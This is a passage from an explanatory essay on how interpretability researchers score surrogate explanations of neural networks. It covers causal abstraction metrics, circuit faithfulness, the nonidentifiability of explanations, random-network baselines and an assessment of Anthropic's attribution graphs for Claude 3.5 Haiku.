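| P off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q off | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |

Only "P or Q" matches the network on every query. The other three surrogates tie, although "Always 1" contains no causes at all. As with the house with two fires, switching off either pathway alone changes nothing, so each has a causal strength of zero, and "Always 1" is right about both strengths. It is wrong only when both pathways are off. In the earlier example, someone had to add the pair of fires to the list of causes and decide how much it counted. Here μ sets how much the case with both pathways off counts, and μ can be badly chosen. If the query without ablation had 97% of the weight and the others 1% each, all three wrong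 surrogates would score 0.99.

Now suppose that researchers test each surrogate only by switching off what it leaves out. For "P alone" they switch off Q, and the output is still 1, as the surrogate predicts. For "Q alone" they switch off P, with the same result. "P or Q" leaves nothing out, so they run the network as it is. All three score 1. (For "Always 1" they switch off both pathways, and it fails.)

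This test does show that P is enough to produce the output, and that Q is too. "P alone" is true if it means only that P is enough, but false if it also implies that the output would disappear without P, which this method doesn't test.

### Reading activations

Existing scores for surrogates fit into the scheme, although their users rarely spell out all three choices.

Probe accuracy is one of the simplest measures. Researchers record a network's activations on many inputs and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from those activations. The score is the share of predictions that are right. In the scheme, μ contains only observations, ℰ usually contains linear classifiers, and D counts mistakes.

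The bank's network receives each applicant's address, so a probe could probably read the address from the first layer with perfect accuracy, even though the address never affects the score. The probe's accuracy would show that the first layer's activations contain the address, but not whether the network uses it, because μ includes no interventions.

### Switching components off

Researchers do intervene on the network to measure circuit faithfulness. They ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and compare the output with that of the intact network. Both "P alone" and "Q alone" passed this test.

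Circuits fit the scheme a little awkwardly. L compares surrogates fairly only if μ is the same for all of them, but each circuit leaves out different components, so researchers perform a different intervention for each one. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* solves this by treating the ablated network as the surrogate. Researchers can then test every circuit on the same query, which is what the intact network would output.

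Researchers must also decide what it means to switch a unit "off". Suppose a single unit in the bank's network adds the 20 points for a salary above £30,000, and half the applicants earn that much. Setting the unit to zero lowers a well-paid applicant's score by 20 points. Setting it to its average value, 10, lowers her score by 10. Replacing it with the unit's value for another applicant chosen at random lowers her score by 20 points or not at all.

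*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) measures how much such decisions matter. Its main example is a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model, for completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the right answer is "Mary". The measure is based on the gap between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. The circuit's discoverers had reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's gap.

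The score rose substantially when Miller and colleagues ablated the connections between components instead of whole components. It fell when they used values from other sentences instead of averages, and again when they ablated at every word position instead of only those specified in the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did, and others gave scores below 0%, meaning it favoured the wrong name.

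The score also depended on whether the percentage was calculated from the totals or calculated for each sentence and then averaged. For example, if the full model's gap is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 2 and 1.5, the circuit recovers 3.5 of the total of 5, or 70%. But it recovers 50% on the first sentence and 150% on the second, which average to 100%. Averaging the percentages gave substantially higher figures for the real circuit too. Results also varied widely between sentences, so the circuit could match the model on average while failing to match it on many individual sentences.

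A second experiment by Miller and colleagues suggests that circuit scores are meaningful once the kind of ablation is specified. They studied tiny networks that a program had built to carry out known algorithms. In one network, a certain connection carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's value with one from another input therefore does no damage, so the circuit doesn't need the connection under that kind of ablation. It does need the connection if ablation means setting the value to zero, because that destroys the information. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on these networks, but they recovered the correct circuits perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit with the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

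The kind of ablation is part of the question being asked. A researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 comes to produce a name at all should set components to zero, while averages are the better choice if the question is only how it produces the right name. Two circuits with different scores may therefore both be good answers to different questions.

### Interchange interventions

Switching a component off checks whether it matters, but not whether it plays the role that a causal model gives it. For that, researchers swap values between inputs. An interchange intervention has four steps:

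1. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
2. Run the network on the source and record the activation matched to one variable of the causal model.
3. Run the network on the base, but overwrite that activation with the recorded value.
4. Make the same swap in the causal model and check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the surrogate and the network agree. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, it equals 1 − L when μ gives every swap the same weight, ℰ contains the possible ways of matching variables to activations, and D is 0 for agreement and 1 for disagreement.

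Interchange intervention accuracy is a stricter measure than comparing outputs on ordinary inputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gives the right output for all four of its possible inputs but scores 81.25%, because 6 of 32 swaps fail. The four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, each tested on the causal model's two intermediate variables, which gives 32 swaps.

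Interchange interventions also reveal the error in "P alone". Suppose one input activates both pathways and another activates neither. If researchers use the first input as the base and copy in P's value from the second, Q keeps the output at 1, but "P alone" predicts 0. The surrogate and the network agree on the other three ordered pairs of inputs, so the score is 0.75.

The same method can rank the two faulty matches from the previous section, both of which exact causal abstraction rules out. One matches the variable for "earns more than £30,000", worth 20 points, to a unit that carries only 10 of them, while a second unit carries the rest. The other matches the same variable to a unit that does nothing.

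Take a well-paid applicant who owes £10,000 and swap in the value for a badly paid one. The causal model predicts that her score will fall from 10 to −10 and that the bank will refuse her. If the matched unit carries half the points, her score falls only to 0, and the bank still lends. Suppose that debts range evenly from nothing to £20,000, whatever people earn, and that half the applicants are well paid. Over all pairs of applicants, the results are:

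| | Unit carries half the points | Unit does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange intervention accuracy (decisions) | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Average gap in score | 5 points | 10 points |
| Largest gap in score | 10 points | 20 points |

The half-right match scores higher in every row, as it should. But the score of 0.75 for a unit that does nothing is inflated. In half of the pairs, both applicants are on the same side of £30,000, so the swap changes nothing and the outputs agree automatically. If μ contained only pairs on opposite sides, the half-right match would score 0.75 and the unit that does nothing would score 0.5.

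*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) breaks down the single score by looking for sets of inputs on which every swap succeeds. For the unit that carries half the points, one such set contains the applicants who owe £5,000 or less and those who owe more than £15,000. The bank lends to everyone in the first group and no one in the second, whatever they earn. Every swap within this set succeeds because income makes no difference to the decision there, so the reason a surrogate succeeds on a set of inputs matters as well as the set's size.

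A network may also spread one variable over several units, as this one does with income. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) allows for this by rotating the activation coordinates before the swap and rotating them back afterwards. For the bank, one of the new coordinates could be proportional to the sum of the two income units. Swapping that coordinate moves all 20 points, and the score rises to 1.

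### The worst error or the average one

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that causal abstraction, the theory behind these swaps, doesn't specify which interventions to test. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) extended the theory to models that are only roughly right, so exact agreement isn't always required.

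One example is El Niño, a warming of the Pacific. A detailed model contains the wind speed and sea temperature at every point on a grid, while a simple one has a single variable for each. To compare them, one intervenes on the detailed winds and works out the overall sea temperature in two ways. The first is to calculate the detailed temperatures and then summarise them. The second is to summarise the winds and then use the simple model to predict the temperature. The difference between the two results is the simple model's error for that intervention. Its distance from the detailed model is the largest such error over all the allowed interventions and background conditions. If the distance is at most some number α, the simple model is an α-approximate abstraction.

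The largest gap suits someone who needs a guarantee, but it can depend on interventions that nobody would carry out. Beckers and colleagues give the example of heating a room to 70°F, which one could in principle do by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. A model that treats the room as having one temperature would do very badly there. They therefore also define a distance that averages over the detailed ways of carrying out an intervention, weighted by how likely each is. If the heater has a fan, the frozen room is very unlikely, so it counts for little in the average. Another of their measures is the probability of an error above a chosen size, which works for people who don't mind small errors.

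When outputs can only be 0 or 1, the largest gap is too crude to be much use. Any surrogate that makes even one mistake gets the worst possible score, so "P alone" scores as badly as a surrogate that is wrong about all four queries.

Older measures compare causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. One counts the pairs of variables whose arrows differ, so it treats every mistake alike, as the city-block distance did for the weather. Another counts the pairs for which changing the first variable has different effects on the second in the two graphs. Beckers and colleagues object that this second measure ignores how large the difference is and changes only one variable at a time. "Always 1" illustrates the latter problem, because it gives the right output whenever only one pathway is off.

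They leave the choice of distance to the researcher, since two people studying the same data may care about different variables.

### The parts that a surrogate leaves out

Interchange interventions change only the activations that a researcher has matched to a variable. Suppose the network with two pathways also has a third pathway, R, which would turn the output to 1 but stays inactive on every ordinary input. "P or Q" would get a perfect score on every swap, even though it is wrong about what happens when someone activates R.

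Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, propose a score that covers such cases, the Causal Abstraction Error. Like L, it averages the gaps between the two models, but its interventions also overwrite the unmatched parts with random values. If the output changes, the surrogate should have included those parts.

The researchers compared more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems with known correct explanations, including a gas, predators and prey, and a computer chip. They also built six experiments in which the faulty explanation was especially hard to tell from the correct one. Interchange intervention accuracy detected the fault in two of the six. The new score detected it in all six, but missed two when the researchers removed the interventions on unmatched parts.

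This is good evidence that a measure should test what a surrogate leaves out. It is less clear that R should always count against "P or Q". Someone who plans to edit the network needs to know about R, but someone who only wants to understand the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs may not. Random values can also put a network into states it would never otherwise reach. In one experiment they raised the error of the correct explanation, which made the faulty one harder to detect.

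### How much the weights matter

In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) measured the effect of changing μ while keeping the surrogate fixed. The network recognised handwritten digits, and the surrogate compressed one of its layers from 512 units to 256. In each test, a random selection of the surrogate's units took their values from another image, as did the corresponding parts of the network. The surrogate and the network agreed on 98.4% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. A cruder surrogate, which kept 256 units at random, agreed with the network on 95.4% of tests at the 10% chance.

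The choice of distance measure, D, also mattered, but only under the severe swaps. In a separate comparison with a 50% chance of swapping, the score was 0.674 when Asiaee counted disagreements and 0.578 with a measure based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When the chance of swapping was 20% or less, there was no detectable difference between the measures.

Researchers can rarely run every query, so a reported score is usually an estimate of 1 − L from a sample. By a standard formula that Asiaee uses, 738 random tests are enough for 95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.05 of the true value. This holds only if researchers fix the number of tests in advance. If they keep checking and stop when the score looks good, they need the wider intervals given in the paper. Under the paper's method, they can also focus on interventions where they expect failures, as long as they reweight the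 results to match the original μ.

Rare mistakes take more tests to find. If a surrogate is wrong about one query in ten, 29 random tests give a 95% chance of catching at least one mistake. If it is wrong about one in a hundred, the same chance requires about 300 tests. Random tests drawn from μ will never reveal a mistake about a query that has no weight in μ. For example, if researchers ran the two-pathway network a million times with Q switched off, "P alone" would be right every time.

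## When does a high score mislead?

A surrogate can score well without describing how the network works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways this happens. The result may depend on luck or arbitrary settings, a problem statisticians call estimation error. The researchers may have considered only poor surrogates, so even the best one is wrong about a lot. Several incompatible surrogates may fit equally well. Or the score may measure something other than what the researchers claim.

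Running the same method on a network with random weights can expose some of these failures. Such a network has learned nothing, so if the method still explains how it does a task, the method or the claim is flawed.

### Lucky correlations

In the paper's main demonstration, the researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a copy of BERT, an early language model, whose weights were random. They averaged each sentence's activations and looked for correlations with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations passed the usual test of significance, meaning that chance alone would produce one as strong less than 5% of the time.

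If enough correlations are tested, some will almost certainly pass by chance. At a 5% threshold, about 10 out of 200 will. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.025%. The researchers deliberately left out this correction to imitate the salmon study, and they didn't expect the correlations to pass if it were applied.

Arbitrary choices can matter as much as luck. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and concluded that the evidence for circuits did not hold up when they changed. More data and repeated runs reduce this kind of error, or at least show how large it is, but they don't help with the other three failures.

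### When every candidate is poor

Suppose a network completes 90% of the sentences in a task by one mechanism and the rest by another. Researchers who look for a single small circuit may find one that describes the first mechanism. That circuit could score 0.9 and be wrong about every remaining sentence, however much data they collect.

This may happen in practice, because researchers usually assume that a model uses the same mechanism for every example of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for different variants of one task can share few connections and do badly on each other's examples. It proposes grouping the examples first and finding a circuit for each group. These groups are hypotheses, which researchers test by checking whether each circuit does better on its own group.

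A poor class of surrogates is easier to detect than the other failures, because even its best member has a noticeable error. But researchers have to report that error, not just that their surrogate beat its rivals.

### Thousands of perfect scores

An explanation is identifiable if enough evidence would single it out. In the scheme of queries, surrogates and discrepancies, this means exactly one surrogate has the lowest error, apart from differences everyone agrees to ignore, such as variable names.

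In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each. It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Several algorithms can compute this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the second is 1 and the first is 0.

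The researchers removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still gave all the right answers. They then interpreted the units in each circuit as logical steps, such as "and" or "or". On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of 45,543. Working in the opposite direction, they started with two algorithms and looked for units that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 matches that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

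Counting circuits may overstate the disagreement, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. But the two algorithms take different steps, and swapping values between inputs ruled out neither.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the number of units per hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. Training a network on up to four logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a bigger network that classified handwritten digits as 0 or 1, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

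These are toy networks. For language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be equally faithful to the same behaviour. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

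### Maps that do the network's work

Researchers sometimes rotate activations before swapping them. This rotation is an example of an alignment map, a reversible change of coordinates. Most researchers use linear maps, but causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a restriction like linearity, and under fairly mild assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that does the task.

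The bank's network shows how this can happen. Suppose every applicant owes £10,000, so that the network lends only to those who earn more than £30,000. One layer has a unit for "well paid" and another for "northern", which the later layers ignore. An absurd algorithm calls an applicant "matched" if she is either both well paid and northern or neither. It lends if the answers to "matched?" and "northern?" are the same:

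| Applicant | Matched? | Northern? | Algorithm | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well paid, north | yes | yes | lend | lend |
| Well paid, south | no | no | lend | lend |
| Badly paid, north | no | yes | refuse | refuse |
| Badly paid, south | yes | no | refuse | refuse |

An alignment map can convert the two units into "matched" and "northern", and convert them back. Suppose we copy "not matched" from a badly paid northerner into a well-paid one. The algorithm now refuses her. The map converts "not matched, northern" back into "badly paid, northern", so the network refuses her too. Every other swap also succeeds, so the algorithm scores 100%, although the network never uses anyone's address. No rotation of the two units could do this. "Matched" combines pay and address just as David Miller's "Minnesotan" combined heat and rain, and an unrestricted map lets researchers choose whatever variables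 suit their algorithm.

The general proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, so the map can recover the input from them. It also assumes that, for any output, each layer has some activations that would produce it, and that the network has enough units to hold the algorithm's variables. The map can then compute the variables itself and, after a swap, set the activations to values that give the required answer.

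Sutter and colleagues showed that a computer can learn such maps. They used Pythia, a family of language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, it scored 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. A linear map came close to a perfect score only when the model had finished training.

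These maps had partly memorised the names. When the researchers trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low. Testing on new sentences with familiar names hadn't revealed the problem.

### Scores that measure something else

In the random BERT, a probe also predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative better than chance. Words such as "awful" leave traces in the activations even when the weights are random, and the probe may have picked these up. As with the addresses in the bank's network, the probe shows only that the information is there, not that the network has learned to work it out.

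Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers then use a language model to describe each latent in words, and test how well the description predicts where in a text the latent is active. A high score seems to show that the autoencoder has found a concept the original network learned.

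In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. The trained and random models often got similar scores, especially when the models were large. Scores were near chance only in a control experiment, where they replaced the code for each word with new random numbers every time the word occurred.

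Many latents in the random models responded to a single word, such as "papers", which made them easy to describe. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, so measuring this range did separate trained from random models. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't show that autoencoders have found something the model learned, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

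In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The researchers also trained autoencoders on real language models while keeping some of the autoencoders' parts random or nearly random. These scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On a test of editing the model, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. One version let each dictionary direction turn up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, so it may still have learned something useful.

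A faithful circuit can also fail to support the claims people make about it. A circuit that turns up for every task explains little about how the model does any one of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were consistent across inputs but overlapped heavily between tasks. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between inputs.

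### Comparing with random networks

To test a score against random networks, researchers apply the same method to B randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or just under 1%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports this test for three kinds of probe. Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not do significantly better in any layer than in the random copies. Probes for parts of speech did significantly better than in the random copies only in the middle layers. The last experiment used a Pythia model to predict the locations of places from their names. The codes for the words already accounted for about 45% of the variation before any layer had processed them. Random layers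 reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

The sentiment test found no clear gain from training, but BERT's layers may still contain information about sentiment. The choice of random network also matters. To find out what the layers add to the words, researchers should randomise the layers and keep the word codes, as in the experiment on places.

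Artefacts of this kind can remain even if researchers randomise all the weights, although the paper also claims they cannot. A random network can still pass a test at the 5% level about one time in twenty, and testing many layers makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance.

This comparison doesn't help choose between explanations that all do better on the trained network than on random ones. In the two-pathway network, "P alone" and "Q alone" could both pass easily.

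### Ruling out rivals

Richer interventions can eliminate some rivals, and adding queries never adds a surrogate to the set with perfect scores. For the two-pathway network, intervening on one pathway at a time is enough to leave only "P or Q", but this requires knowing where the pathways are. In a large network, a backup pathway may become active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

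Researchers can also restrict the class of surrogates. Allowing only linear maps rules out the trick with "matched" applicants, but it may also hide something that the network represents non-linearly. It also doesn't exclude every false match. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable researchers are looking for. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps if there is reason to think the network represents the feature linearly.

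When several theories fit the data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) develop criteria of this kind for mechanistic interpretability in *Evaluating Explanations*. Simplicity can rule out some explanations, but Méloux and colleagues found that it didn't leave only one for their networks. They also ask whether having one extra unit is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation.

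Preferring simpler surrogates can even lead to the wrong choice. When "P alone", "Q alone" and "P or Q" tie for circuit faithfulness, a preference for small circuits rules out "P or Q", the only one that is right about every intervention. It also gives no basis for choosing between the other two, because their pathways are identical.

If several surrogates pass the tests, researchers can report all of them. For the two-pathway network, if they had tested only circuit faithfulness, they would report that either pathway is enough to produce the output and that "P alone", "Q alone" and "P or Q" all fit the evidence. A set of 45,543 explanations is too large to read, but researchers could summarise what the explanations have in common and where they differ. In large networks, researchers can't list every surrogate that passes, so they may mistake the ones they found for the whole set.

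Méloux and colleagues point out that people may not need a unique explanation if they only want to predict or control the network. This is reasonable when the surviving explanations agree about what a planned change will do. If they disagree, it matters which one is used. For example, someone who relied on "P alone" to stop an unwanted output would switch off P, and the output would continue.

### Could one algorithm still be the true one?

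A realist can accept all these results and still believe that a network implements one particular algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents causal abstraction as a theory of what implementing an algorithm means. Several surrogates may fit because the evidence is too weak to separate them, just as altitude and dirty water both fitted the cholera figures. In the two-pathway network, the realist is right that "P or Q" describes what happens, even if a particular test can't distinguish it from "P alone".

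*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't reject this view, but argues that a realist needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. The most direct evidence would come from an intervention for which the rival algorithms predict different results. The favoured algorithm should also keep its high score on unfamiliar inputs and when researchers disturb the parts of the network it leaves out, and it should match the trained network better than it matches random copies of that network. The realist also needs a reason, other than the high score, for allowing one kind of alignment map and not another.

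*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement under interventions may not show where the network represents each variable. A realist who claims to know these locations needs separate evidence.

Apparent rivals may also be versions of the same mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that were functionally interchangeable in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. This helps a realist who cares more about what the network computes than about which parts compute it. But *Explanation Multiplicity* tested its own circuits and found they were not interchangeable, so researchers have to check each case.

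Some rival algorithms might predict the same result for every possible intervention on a network. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. No experiment on the network could show which of two such algorithms is true. A realist could still insist that only one is, but it seems more sensible to treat them as two descriptions of the same computation.

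## How close to the truth is a published surrogate of a language model?

Méloux and colleagues listed every explanation that fit their toy networks, but a language model is far too large for that. Researchers can still test a particular surrogate's claims one at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a surrogate developed at Anthropic, along with many of the tests needed to judge it. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

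Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained a newer surrogate for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with about 8 billion weights. They measured how much of the model's activity the surrogate reproduces but report no intervention tests, so the 2025 surrogate is still the better one to judge.

### How the surrogate works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its two main kinds of layer are attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process the information at each token. The units in the MLP layers are hard to interpret because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

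The researchers therefore replaced the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, an extra network trained to reproduce those layers' outputs. Each of its units, which they call features, reads the model's activity at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The training penalises active features, so only a few are active at once, about 235 of 30 million on an average token in the largest transcoder for Haiku. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas.

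The features don't reproduce the MLP outputs exactly. The average error was about 22% for Haiku and 11.5% for a small research model with 18 layers. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add an error term at each layer and token, equal to whatever the features missed. They also run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the numbers by which it rescales its activations. They hold all of these fixed. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

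This exact match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms guarantee it however bad the features are. The pendulum law with an adjusted value for gravity also fitted the swings that people had already measured.

On the original prompt, the error terms are omissions, because the researchers mark them as unexplained and make no claim about what produces them. They become idealisations when someone uses the surrogate to predict the effect of an intervention, because the local replacement model keeps them constant, while the activity they stand for might change in the language model. The same is true of the attention patterns.

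The researchers then draw an attribution graph, whose arrows show how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. Because a full graph can have millions of arrows, they remove the less important parts. The reduced graph typically keeps a tenth of the features and error terms and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They also group similar features by hand.

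### How often the outputs agree

A harder test is to run the replacement model without error terms or fixed attention, so that mistakes in one layer can affect the next. Run this way, the replacement for the 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this figure as agreement on about half of the prompts from the Pile, a large public collection of text. But Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly and with less than 80% confidence. This removed the easiest tokens, on which the surrogate would probably have done better. The figure is also weak evidence about Haiku, which is a different model with a different transcoder.

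On other prompts, agreement can be much higher. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion weights matched it on 98.7% of tokens in that study's own tasks. The networks and transcoders also differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the prompts. Still, neither number measures the accuracy of replacement models in general.

Each graph has a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to the words of the prompt through features alone. The rest comes from unexplained error terms. For one representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", where the next word is "telephone", the 18-layer model's graph scored 0.61, so error terms supplied 39% of the influence.

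Zhuo and colleagues' surrogate had an average replacement score of 0.617 over 100 prompts and left 27% of the variation in the MLP outputs unexplained. They also found that a surrogate can do better on one of these measures and worse on the other. One version left 32% of the variation unexplained and another left 28%, but the first had the higher replacement score, 0.589 against 0.577. They attribute the higher score to the first version's larger number of active features, 452 per token against 360, which gave influence more routes through the graph.

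### How well it predicts interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graphs predict the effects of changing the original model. For 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph, measured how much the later features changed, and compared those changes with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked every effect correctly and 0 that its ranking was unrelated to the real one.

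This is good evidence that the graphs usually identify which features matter to which. But a rank correlation depends only on order, so a graph that made every effect ten times too large would score just as well. The comparison also ignored whether an effect was positive or negative, so it can't show that the graph correctly distinguishes promoting a feature from suppressing it.

In another test, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the 18-layer original, and compared the results layer by layer. One layer later, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer.

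The surrogate predicted the directions of effects much better than their sizes. The errors in size were worse for larger transcoders, even though these reproduce the model's ordinary activity better, so a surrogate can become more accurate in one respect and less accurate in another. The researchers suspect that the size errors arise because the local replacement model uses fixed rescaling numbers, while the original model rescales its activations again after a change.

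### A verdict on 36 + 59

A single addition problem shows how to turn such evidence into a verdict. When Haiku receives "calc: 36+59=", it answers 95.

The explanandum is the model's answer, 95. The target of approximation is how that answer and the features leading to it change when someone reverses a group of features, setting each to the negative of its normal value. The contrast for each group is therefore its reversed value, not its absence. The range is this one prompt, with attention held fixed.

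According to the graph, Haiku computes the sum along several paths at once. One path deals only with the last digits. Features for 6 and 9 activate a feature for "6 + 9", which activates one for sums that end in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer, and one of their features responds to sums near 92. Together, the paths produce 95.

When the researchers reversed the features for the 6, Haiku answered 98. They tentatively suggest that Haiku kept the 9 in the tens place and got the last digit by adding 9 to itself, which makes 18. By the same rule, reversing the features for the 9 should give 92, because 6 and 6 make 12.

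| Claim | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The last digits of 36 and 59 determine the last digit of the answer | Reversing either digit's features suppresses "ends in 5" and changes the answer | Tested and right |
| A largely separate path estimates the answer's size | Reversing the digit features leaves this path mostly intact, and reversing the size features leaves the digit path alone | Tested and right |
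| Without one digit, Haiku adds the other to itself | Reversing the 6 gives 98, as expected, but reversing the 9 gives 91 instead of 92 | Tested and wrong |
| Each arrow is as strong as the graph shows | The researchers mainly checked the direction of effects | Untested |
| The paths would work the same way if attention could change | The researchers held attention fixed | Untested |

Part of the evidence for the first two claims is weaker than it looks. When attention is fixed, an intervention will almost certainly confirm a direct arrow from one feature to the next, because the method calculates the arrow and the intervention's direct effect from the same weights. Ameisen and colleagues say the real test is whether the later, indirect effects appear. In this case the answer changed, so they did appear.

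The researchers also tried interventions over different ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. This is a mild form of choosing the method after seeing the results, so the results are more useful for showing that an effect exists than for measuring its size. In the companion paper, Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and feature groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which rules out one way of fitting the explanation to the results.

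We can measure the failed rule's error by comparing the causal strengths it implies with the actual ones. Reversing the features for the 9 changes the answer from 95 to 91, so their strength is 4, but the rule implies 3. For the 6, the rule correctly implies −3. The summed error is 1, which is small next to effects of 4 and 3. But if only exact answers count, the rule fails one of its two tests. The rule is also an addition to the graph, so dropping it doesn't affect the first two claims.

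The unexplained error terms may be a larger problem. If they had as much influence here as they did for the "telephone" prompt, the account of the two paths would leave out more than a third of what leads to the answer.

I therefore think the surrogate is close to the truth about which digits affect which part of the answer, and about the division of work between the paths. There isn't enough evidence to say the same about the strength of each path.

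### Changing an idealised assumption

The last step is to vary an assumption and see whether the claims still hold. Fixed attention would be the most useful assumption to vary, but the published measurements don't allow it. Ameisen and colleagues compared the local replacement model with the original, but they fixed attention in both, so the comparison can't show how much error the assumption introduces.

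Some of the researchers' examples show that a graph can omit an important part of the model's computation. In one, they gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it doesn't explain how Haiku knew that 1945 was correct, because that step depends on where the model directs its attention. The researchers say that in many such cases the graphs are "essentially useless".

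The data do allow a comparison for another assumption, that a single feature can write to many layers. Ameisen and colleagues also trained ordinary transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer. For the "telephone" prompt, using these lowered the replacement score from 0.61 to 0.37, although the two kinds of transcoder predicted the direction of intervention effects about equally well.

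The choice of transcoder made more difference to the number of steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark", the ordinary transcoders show a path of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapses these steps into features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. The simpler graph is wrong about this chain if the original model contains it.

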